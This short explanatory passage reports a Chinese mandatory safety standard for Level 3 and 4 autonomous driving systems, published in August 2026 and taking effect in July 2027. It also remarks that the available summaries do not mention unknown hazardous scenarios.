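In August 2026, China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems that takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard requires safety assurance throughout the product's life, measures against misuse, and tests in simulation, on test sites and on roads.

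None of these summaries mentions unknown hazardous scenarios, but the full legal texts may still require manufacturers to look for such scenarios or limit the risk from them.
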